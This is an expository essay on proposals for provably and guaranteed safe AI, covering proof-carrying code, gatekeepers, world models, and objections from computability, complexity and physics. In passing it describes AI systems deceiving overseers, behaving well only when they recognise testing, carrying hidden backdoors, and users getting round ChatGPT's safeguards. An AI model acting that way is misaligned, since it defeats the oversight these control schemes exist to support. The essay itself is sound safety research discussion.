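# Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI: the proposals, the objections from computability, and the replies

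## What the two proposals ask for

Provably safe AI is a proposal to control powerful AI systems by mathematical proof. People would run such a system, or let it act, only after a proof shows that doing so meets a written safety requirement. Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a wider family of designs that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the chance of harm. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research in California made the stricter proposal first. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that only provable safety would guarantee human control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the wider family. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark,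 Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Both papers draw on formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Chip designers have used these methods routinely since about 2000. Some critics of extending them to AI argue that no algorithm can decide whether a program is safe, or that the proofs would be too hard to find. Others argue that a proof about a model of the world establishes little about the world itself.

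### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification is a requirement written unambiguously in a logical language. For a program that adds binary numbers, it might be that for every pair of numbers x and y, the program stops and outputs x + y. Testing a million pairs checks only those pairs, while a proof covers every pair. The proof shows that the carrying rule works for the first digit, and that if it works up to some digit, it also works for the next one.

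A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed set of rules. Finding a proof can take experts years, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Checking one is mechanical, since a program only has to confirm each line in turn. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. It takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also expect the standard trick of splitting a proof into parts to make the search easier. If a proof of length 2n splits into two halves of length n, there are 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates to search instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million instead of a trillion.

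The rest of both proposals depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. This lets people use a proof from a source they distrust, including an AI that may be trying to deceive them. The proof can run to millions of lines that nobody reads, as long as people understand the specification and the short program that checks the proof. A proof certificate is a written proof that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it.

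A verifier checks whether a system meets its specification. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, though it may reject safe ones. A complete verifier approves every safe system. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. The safety proposals require soundness but can tolerate some incompleteness, because an engineer whose safe design fails the check can rewrite it in a form that is easier to prove safe.

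### Proof-carrying code and hardware that checks it

Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps. First, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, using whatever learning method works best. AI then rewrites what it has found as proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a checkable proof that running it meets a stated specification. Finally, a global industry standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to check that proof and refuse to run any code that fails the check.

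Proof-carrying code dates from George Necula's 1998 thesis, and its early uses were modest, such as guaranteeing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. The 2023 plan extends the idea to whole AI systems. People keep control of the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out. The hard parts are writing the code and proving it correct. Human experts had done both for seL4, the small core of an operating system, with what the paper calls "gargantuan effort", and the plan depends on AI becoming able to do the same work quickly and at scale. Checking the proofs should add little to run time, because an operating system can keep a record of those it has already checked.

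Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful deployed systems will not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. The inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. In their view, networks are so effective because they can learn by small continuous adjustments, and this advantage ends when training ends. After that, a network is one of many ways to run a computation in parallel, and ordinary verified software could replace it without running slower. An AI might write that software directly, putting its own knowledge into code, though Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI could do this well, by which time it may be too late. Alternatively, a second AI would examine the network and extract its algorithm using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally.

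In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described how he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and produced Python code for the method the network had learned. Tegmark and Liu translated the code into Dafny, a language built for verification, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example, and addition is much simpler than what a language model has learned about chemistry or persuasion. To address the problem of scale, he conjectured that most of a large model's parameters store facts, and that only the small remainder, the algorithms, needs proof. If that is wrong, the extracted programs may be as hard to verify as the networks they replace.

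The design also covers hardware, because verified software gives no protection if an attacker can run other software instead. A provable contract is a set of formally specified rules, which secure hardware enforces by checking compliance before a physical action takes place. The hardware might check a cryptographic signature, or the proof attached to a piece of code. Provable contracts generalise the "smart contracts" of blockchains, which are programs that release a payment only when coded conditions hold. Provably compliant hardware operates under a provable contract. A graphics chip of this kind could not run code without a valid proof, whoever owned the chip. Provable meta-contracts restrict how anyone may create or change other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure.

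Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and releases the virus from drones. Checks would stop the attack at every stage. The design software would output only molecules proven safe for humans, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the synthesiser and the drones would need proofs of their own. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can log in to a machine without valid credentials, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to formalise "safe for humans". They propose starting with what is easy to specify, such as chips that stop working after a set date, outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stops sending the digital tokens that keep them running. They would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that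 run AGI and the factories that make them.

The hardware must also survive physical attack. The paper proposes sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys, but notes that an adversary could trigger the erasure to disable the device.

### The 2024 framework

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise the scheme into three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which behaviours or effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier shows, relative to that world model, that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model is the main addition. Without one, a proof can relate a system's outputs only to its inputs. For example, it can show that a drug-design program always outputs a well-formed chemical formula, but not whether the molecule is toxic.

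Their Definition 3.1 sets three criteria for a GS AI system:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds in the limit of unlimited computation, or something comparable.
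3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, erring where feasible on the side of allowing for too much (a sound overapproximation, in the technical term).

An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions from its observations so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the model represent uncertainty about which distribution is right, in addition to the chance that each distribution describes. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm, to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

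Each component can be weak or strong, and the paper grades all three by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
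| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with randomised content |
| 4 | Models formally verified as faithful abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top, neural networks to recognise human concepts | Black-box fuzzing |
| 5 | None needed: the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by humans | White-box fuzzing |
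| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

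In fuzzing, an automated tool feeds inputs to a system, watches the response and adjusts the next inputs to provoke a failure. White-box fuzzing also examines the system's internal states. At level 9, the true probability of failure is never higher than the verifier's figure. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where that figure is zero. The authors think level 9 is enough for such proofs, since people need to understand only the checker.

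The paper states that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But Definition 3.1 also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, which are the only kind that levels 6 and 7 offer. A system could therefore meet the definition even if its verifier, stopped after any finite time, gives no indication of how much it has missed. What "guaranteed" means depends on the verifier's level. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser model of the people around it.

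The paper's first worked example is translating old software from C into Rust. C leaves memory management to the programmer, whose mistakes are a common source of security holes, while Rust's compiler rules out many of these mistakes. The AI system is a large language model that writes the Rust code. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one in the relevant program state and free of specified classes of vulnerability. The small world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model that lists what an attacker can and cannot do. The example doesn't specify a verifier, but a proof checker would suit. The language model would submit its Rust code with a proof of both properties, and the checker would accept the submission or return it.

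Even in this case, somebody has to decide which behaviour the translation must preserve, because a perfectly faithful one would reproduce any memory errors in the C program. The reported solutions cover only simple instances, such as programs that compute a result and change nothing else. Still, the example suits the method, because nearly everything that matters happens inside a computer. The same list later includes a "climate agent" that would design geoengineering schemes and prove that they stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, which requires a trustworthy model of the whole climate system.

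### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the framework's lead author, had already begun to turn one version of it into a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) builds the programme around a gatekeeper that clears an AI system for deployment only if a valid proof certificate shows that the system as a whole keeps the risk of unsafe behaviour below a set limit. The proof must hold for every plausible starting condition of the system's environment. AI models near human level would help experts write the world model and the specification, and teams of people would audit both. Other models would search for proofs, and the proof checker would itself be formally verified. A further training process would make the network that does the actual work easier to verify. The wider 2024 framework also allows checks while a system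 runs, with the verifier approving each output before it takes effect.

His sample specification shows what such a system would have to prove:

P(someone comes to harm if the AI controller acts, and the same person would not have come to harm if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The comparison holds all the unknowns fixed and changes only what the controller does, so accidents that would have happened anyway don't count against the AI. The AI also gets no credit for preventing accidents. An ambulance dispatcher that saved fifty people would fail if it also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one death.

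Dalrymple hoped that a working demonstration would build international agreement to use the most advanced AI only inside such safeguards. The programme has since moved away from that hope. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributed the change to how fast frontier AI was advancing. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models into general tools for AI-assisted verification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

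### The case against relying on testing

Developers already test their models before release, and none of these authors wants them to stop. Their objection is that tests can show that a problem exists but not that there are none. Dalrymple describes an evaluation as giving a model a finite set of prompts and estimating how often its answers are unsafe. Even if the evaluation finds no problems, users may write prompts that nobody tried, or build programs that call the model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, has the same limitation and takes a great deal of human time.

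Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release but whose safeguards users got round within a day. They add that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model, and that for cryptographic reasons the backdoor is hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

They also consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This is weak evidence that the car fails less than once per million miles. If the true rate were exactly one failure per million miles, a million clean miles would still happen about 37 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent confidence would take about three million. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to bully driverless cars once they get used to them. A capable AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well because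 of it.

A flaw that chance would expose once in a billion uses may never trouble ordinary users, but an adversary who searches for it needs to find it only once. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that the adversary will be smarter than any human. They argue, from Gödel's completeness theorem, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a powerful enough AI may well find it. A proof would rule out any violation, because however intelligent a system becomes, they write, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". That is true, but the protection depends on exactly what has been proved impossible and which description of the machine the proof is about.

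### Where the two papers part

Tegmark and Omohundro put "the only path" in their title and wrote that anyone with another approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success. Dalrymple and colleagues treat their framework as one part of a portfolio. Since nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive, they want easily run tests and red-teaming in place now, with stronger guarantees added as they become feasible. They also allow that quantitative guarantees might come from outside GS AI, for example by extracting an interpretable program from a neural network and proving things about it directly, with no separate world model. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped to do. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that it will often be harder than the GS AI approach, citing chess, since the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well, but they leave the question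 to experiment.

The two proposals disagree less about neural networks than they seem to. The 2023 paper expects verified software to replace them, but it also says that an inscrutable system could supply proofs for the actions it recommends. The 2024 framework builds on this latter idea. It allows any internal design, provided that the verifier can check the system or its outputs. This removes the need to understand the network but demands more of the world model, because judging an output on its own requires predicting its effects outside the computer.

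The two proposals differ most in their definition of safety. In his talk, Tegmark wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics, but he asked for less in the law he proposed, which would ban AGI that lacks "quantitative safety bounds at least". In GS AI, such a bound is the normal standard. This makes the idea applicable to messy domains where nobody will ever prove a risk to be zero, but it gives up the claim that harm is impossible, which made the original proposal so attractive against a superhuman opponent. If the risk were exactly Dalrymple's sample limit of one in ten thousand, ten thousand separate deployments would produce about one case of harm, so whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the limit applies to each deployment or to all of them together.

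## Whether undecidability and intractability rule the proposals out

Critics who object that safety is undecidable, or that proofs of safety are too long or too hard to find, rely on correct theorems. The dispute is over whether the proposals need what those theorems rule out.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it correctly in every case. Suppose an algorithm H did. Someone could then write a program D that takes the code of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own code, H's output is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

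Safety is undecidable too. For any program M, we can write a new program that simulates M in isolation and does something unsafe once the simulation ends. The new program is safe exactly if M never halts, so an algorithm that decided safety for every program would also decide halting. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, generalizes this result. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which are easy to decide.

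In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reduction to AI. They assumed that a superintelligent machine could run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so proving it safe would mean proving arbitrary programs safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers reason about particular programs, and that a program that prints one line and stops is perfectly predictable. It adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That second reply is weaker now that AI agents routinely write and run code, but a gatekeeper could demand a proof for each of those programs too.

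In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) set aside the problem of stating what people want by assuming a judge function that marks each output as acceptable or not, given the input. Even then, no verifier can decide for every AI model whether its outputs are always acceptable. A model could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on the model's own code, and produce an unacceptable output exactly when the verifier classifies the model as acceptable.

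Melo and colleagues nonetheless reach a constructive conclusion, reflected in the title of the 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They call "arbitrary" the key word in the theorem. They advise developers to start from a finite set of components proven to have the desired property, and to combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many safe systems without a universal verifier. They would also require every system to halt. A neural network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always does, and if its input has L bits, one could in principle run the judge on all 2ᴸ inputs. More practically, one could run the judge on each output as it appears and replace a bad one with a dummy reply that the judge accepts, which is close to using a gatekeeper. They warn that the guarantee can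 disappear when a developer puts a language model in an agent loop, unless something such as a step counter ends the loop.

Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program could take a number n, simulate a machine M for n steps, and do something unsafe if M has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it is safe on all of them requires deciding whether M halts. A limit on steps that is fixed in advance makes the question decidable, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

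### What a gatekeeper can refuse

These theorems rule out a verifier that is right about every program. A gatekeeper only needs to be sound, since it may reject any program without a proof of safety. Unless someone supplies a proof that M never halts, it rejects the program that simulates M and then does harm.

Some safe programs have no proof of safety. If a sound proof system contained a proof of non-halting for every program that never halts, anyone could decide whether a program halts, which is impossible in general, by running it while searching for a proof that it runs forever. One of the two would eventually succeed. This limit on proof is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A gatekeeper rejects safe programs that lack a proof, which makes the system less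 useful but not less safe.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to rule out the remaining ways to avoid undecidability. One is to argue that real computers are finite, so a checker with enough time could go through every state. He answers with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". No algorithm can decide whether a statement in this logic holds in every finite structure, or even list the statements that do. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement describing a grid of times and memory cells, filled in by M's rules, in which M reaches its halting state. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if M halts. He concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across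 all possible finite hardware.

A gatekeeper only has to judge one design for one machine, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can settle the safety of any single fixed finite system. Sometimes one proof covers every size, as when Tegmark and Liu proved that their extracted program adds numbers of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all such statements, but many individual ones can still be proved.

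He adds that checking even one fixed system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. His example is chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. He concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. This is right if, as is usually assumed, PSPACE-hard problems have no fast general solution. The 2023 and 2024 proposals keep soundness and tractability and give up completeness.

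His theorem on self-modification is more original. He treats one round of self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its successor. He proves that if the rule can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, and some technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next round will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

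That conclusion is too strong. Suppose that a fixed checker, outside the AI's control, installs a new version only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. If the first version is safe, every later one is too, however much the AI's behaviour changes. The theorem does not apply, because this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but says that it reduces the capacity for self-improvement. He denies that proof-carrying code solves the problem, because rechecking has "no general guarantee of correctness". But a sound checker does guarantee that any version it approves meets the specification, although it may never approve the next one.

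He also argues that a supervisor good enough to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so needs its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out the answer for itself, but a short program can check a proof that it could never have found. Another theorem shows that a system can permanently escape detection by any verifier that only watches its behaviour on a finite set of inputs, by misbehaving just outside that set. This formalises the case that Dalrymple and the others make against testing. A proof checker avoids the problem because the proof it checks covers every input.

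Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger case about how these safeguards limit an AI. Under proof-carrying code, an AI cannot carry out legitimate, safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and it must stop and wait for a check each time it changes itself. Under shielding, a simple monitor surrounds the AI and blocks forbidden actions, but the AI also cannot make any decision that the monitor's limited language is unable to express.

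### How much capability survives the refusals

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may refuse by answering "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They prove that a system that is both must answer "don't know" about some programs that people can easily prove well-behaved, which here means that they always halt.

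Their example is a program G that takes another program P and a supposed record of the verifier's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops at once. If the verifier is accurate, G always halts, since it runs P only when P is certain to halt. But the verifier can never conclude that G always halts. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that run, and G would have to return an output different from its own.

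Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that might enter harmful states, and to questions with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, some program has a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but the verifier needs almost T steps to establish this. People do better because they assume that the verifier is accurate, a premise the verifier lacks. If an engineer adds this premise, the result is a new verifier, for which there is another such program. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these are worst cases, and such a verifier might still settle a vast number of interesting cases. Few engineers need programs that read records of their own verifier, though a general-purpose AI might write some.

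In online replies to critics, Omohundro argued that ordinary software should lose little by having to be proved safe. A competent programmer already has an argument for why the code works, and a formal proof is typically only four to ten times as long as the informal version. Some components are hard to predict, such as a search for the solution to a logic puzzle, but the designer can give the search a time limit and a fallback and prove safety without knowing how it will turn out. This argument is persuasive for software that people wrote for reasons they can state, but less so for a plan from a trained network, since there may be nobody who has such reasons to formalise.

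Refusal also has to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. To make proofs easier, they suggest approving a system for a limited period and then checking it again. No theorem quantifies how much useful work would remain, and the amount probably varies a great deal by field, because engineers can rework a chip's circuit until the proof succeeds but medicine doesn't allow that kind of redesign.

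### Proofs that exist but are too long

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that if a safety property can't be proved, it can be violated. They base this on a different theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They apply it to real computers because even the largest have finitely many states. Omohundro later made the broader claim that any safety property that actually holds for a system has a formal proof.

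The claim that every safe system has a proof of its safety is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe exactly. The proof can list every state the machine can reach and confirm that none is unsafe. The claim fails for programs with unlimited memory because of the incompleteness theorem. Even for finite machines, the completeness theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, and listing the states is infeasible for all but the smallest. A controller with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If nobody has found a safety proof for such a machine, it may have a flaw, but it may also be safe and have only proofs that are too long or too hard to find. Refusing to run it may be prudent, but the missing proof does not show that an attacker has anything to exploit.

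Many large machines do have short proofs. Suppose that the 300-bit controller runs an industrial press. One bit records whether the motor is on, and another whether the door latch is open. The other 298 hold timers, settings and whatever logic decides when to issue commands. An interlock must ensure that the motor is never on while the latch is open, and it follows two rules:

- The motor can start only if the latch is closed and there is no command to open it.
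- The latch can open only if the motor is off and there is a command to open it.

The proof has two steps. First, the interlock condition holds at the start, because the motor is off and the latch is closed. Second, if the condition holds at one moment, it also holds at the next, which takes three cases to check. If the motor is on, the latch cannot open. If the latch is open, the motor cannot start. If the motor is off and the latch is closed, the motor cannot start at the same moment as the latch opens, because opening the latch requires a command and starting the motor requires that there be no such command. These three cases cover every state the controller can reach, because the other 298 bits make no difference, even if they hold the output of an AI that nobody understands.

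An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Without one, a tool may have to search a huge number of states. Omohundro mentions that checking a chip's high-precision division circuit took seven and a half hours. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hard part, and engineers make it easier by keeping the safety logic small and separate, as in the press example.

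### Short proofs and complexity classes

There is reason to think that some safe systems have no short proof of safety. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. Whether a circuit gives an unsafe output on some input is in NP, because the bad input is the certificate. Whether the circuit is safe on every input is in coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.

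Deciding whether a circuit is safe on every input is among the hardest problems in coNP. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe but no one has proved, then any proof system whose proofs a gatekeeper can check quickly lacks short proofs for some safe circuits. Even a checker that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof would take too long if the proof were astronomically long.

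Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) presents a hardness result for AI that checks its own understanding of its instructions. In his simplified model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the AI must find out whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints. Young proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP. The proof shows that it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. He infers that any practical system that makes such judgments quickly must be taking shortcuts. The full paper, *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), suggests using response time to test developers' claims about alignment.

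But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a fast answer may only mean that the instance was easy. Chip designers routinely use solvers for problems of this type. The result also does little to weaken the case for proof-carrying designs, which rely on the AI supplying something that is easy to check. Because the problem is in NP, a consistent reading found by the AI can be checked quickly. If no consistent reading exists, there may be no short proof of that, because this is the coNP side of the problem.

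No one knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The theorems of Turing, Rice and Trakhtenbrot hold either way.

### The weights of large neural networks

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a more practical objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He called the weights of large models "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact makes the mathematics easier, but he thinks the conclusions are then irrelevant because real models have numerical bugs.

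Omohundro largely agrees. Researchers can prove bounds on the outputs of simpler networks, but he does not expect this to be practical for transformers, the networks behind current language models. He answers that the gatekeeper checks the proof that comes with each output, so nobody has to reason about the network's weights.

This answers the objection about weights, but only where a checker can assess the output, as with a program or a circuit design. It does not help the part of the 2023 plan that would replace networks with verified software. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and expects that for some tasks people will still have to manage the risks in other ways. A proof that an output is safe also often depends on what happens after someone acts on it, whereas a proof about the weights would concern only numbers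 stored in a computer.

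## Whether a proof about a model can say anything about the world

Even a flawless proof that an AI's plan is safe covers only the plan's effects in a world model, while people carry out the plan in the real world. In an August 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson used this difference to argue in detail against such proofs. He accepts that formal verification works for software, which already consists of symbols that follow exact rules. But he argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules for the threats that matter most. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, quotes and answers his essay in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

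### What verified code leaves unproved

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the descent, or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the total risk to software. If a mission has a 50 per cent chance of failing and verification removes all of the software risk, it still has a 40 per cent chance of failing.

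Dickson draws the same lesson from self-driving cars. Their makers have spent heavily, lives are at stake, and verification helps with particular onboard components, yet no car comes with a guarantee that it will not crash. He thinks such guarantees would be so valuable that we would already see some if they were practical.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He says that splitting the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier has only "moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

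Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, but the beliefs could still be false.

Proponents also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be stored in a network that nobody can audit.

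### Models that are vague but not wrong

Ammann agrees that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a safety proof needs only a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows for everything the real system can do and possibly more. One of her examples is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This prediction is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 or 49, and it is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 won't melt.

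Suppose engineers know only that a train's emergency brake slows it by at least 0.8 metres per second every second. At 40 metres per second, the train stops within 40² ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres. The proof doesn't depend on the number of passengers or the exact state of the rails, as long as braking is never weaker than the assumed minimum. If ice makes it weaker, the model is unsound and the proof no longer guarantees the stopping distance.

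The engineers could assume a minimum braking rate of 0.1, but then the train needs 8,000 metres of clear track, and the railway may be unable to run. If they allowed for the possibility of no braking at all, they could not prove any moving train safe. Hatfield-Dodds raises this difficulty in a comment on Ammann's reply, calling it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations are feasible without being vacuous. His objection is too sweeping for trains, but it is much more plausible for economies or immune systems, where nobody knows a limit that is both reliable and tight enough to be useful.

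Dickson objects that a precise model needs precise starting data. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann replies that only a model that predicts exact values needs complete starting data, and that calculating a limit on a quantity often requires only limits on its starting value.

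Omohundro gave an example of this in an online exchange under Dickson's essay. One can simulate a weight on an ideal spring moment by moment from its equation of motion, but one can also prove that its total energy E never changes. If the spring's stiffness is k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, so an upper limit on the starting energy is enough to limit how far it moves. Another commenter doubted that any such shortcut exists for a brain-sized neural network or for the physical world it acts on. Omohundro granted that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but held that people can still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

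The two sides also disagree about how much physics can help. Omohundro says that known theory already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has simplified models backed by experiments. One of his critics answered that nobody could use quantum field theory alone to work out how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers rely on measurements and generous margins instead. The critic's point matters more for proofs, because they need limits that somebody has established at the scale of brakes or cells.

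Engineers have achieved a great deal with safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but that once engineers had better theory, fewer than 0.4 per cent collapsed per decade. These are measured failure rates rather than proofs, and bridges don't have to carry loads chosen by an intelligent opponent to break them.

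### Bounded risk, and how model errors add up

Dickson thought the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñé objected that the 2024 framework requires only a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple had already made this distinction in *A list of core AI safety problems*, where he wrote that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, but that it is possible to get guaranteed bounds on the probability.

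Dickson replied that for the gravest threats, only near-certainty is interesting. A DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen one time in a hundred is useless. He also suspected that even 50 per cent confidence would require a model nearly as detailed as near-certainty would. He is right about the 2023 paper, which does promise certainty. His argument is less decisive against the 2024 framework, because limiting the chance of harm to one in a billion would be valuable. But such a limit is meaningful only if the chance that the model is wrong is just as small.

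In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a safety proof about a model holds in reality. If the proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the model holds for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, and for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A policy proved safe in the model is therefore safe in reality with at least that probability.

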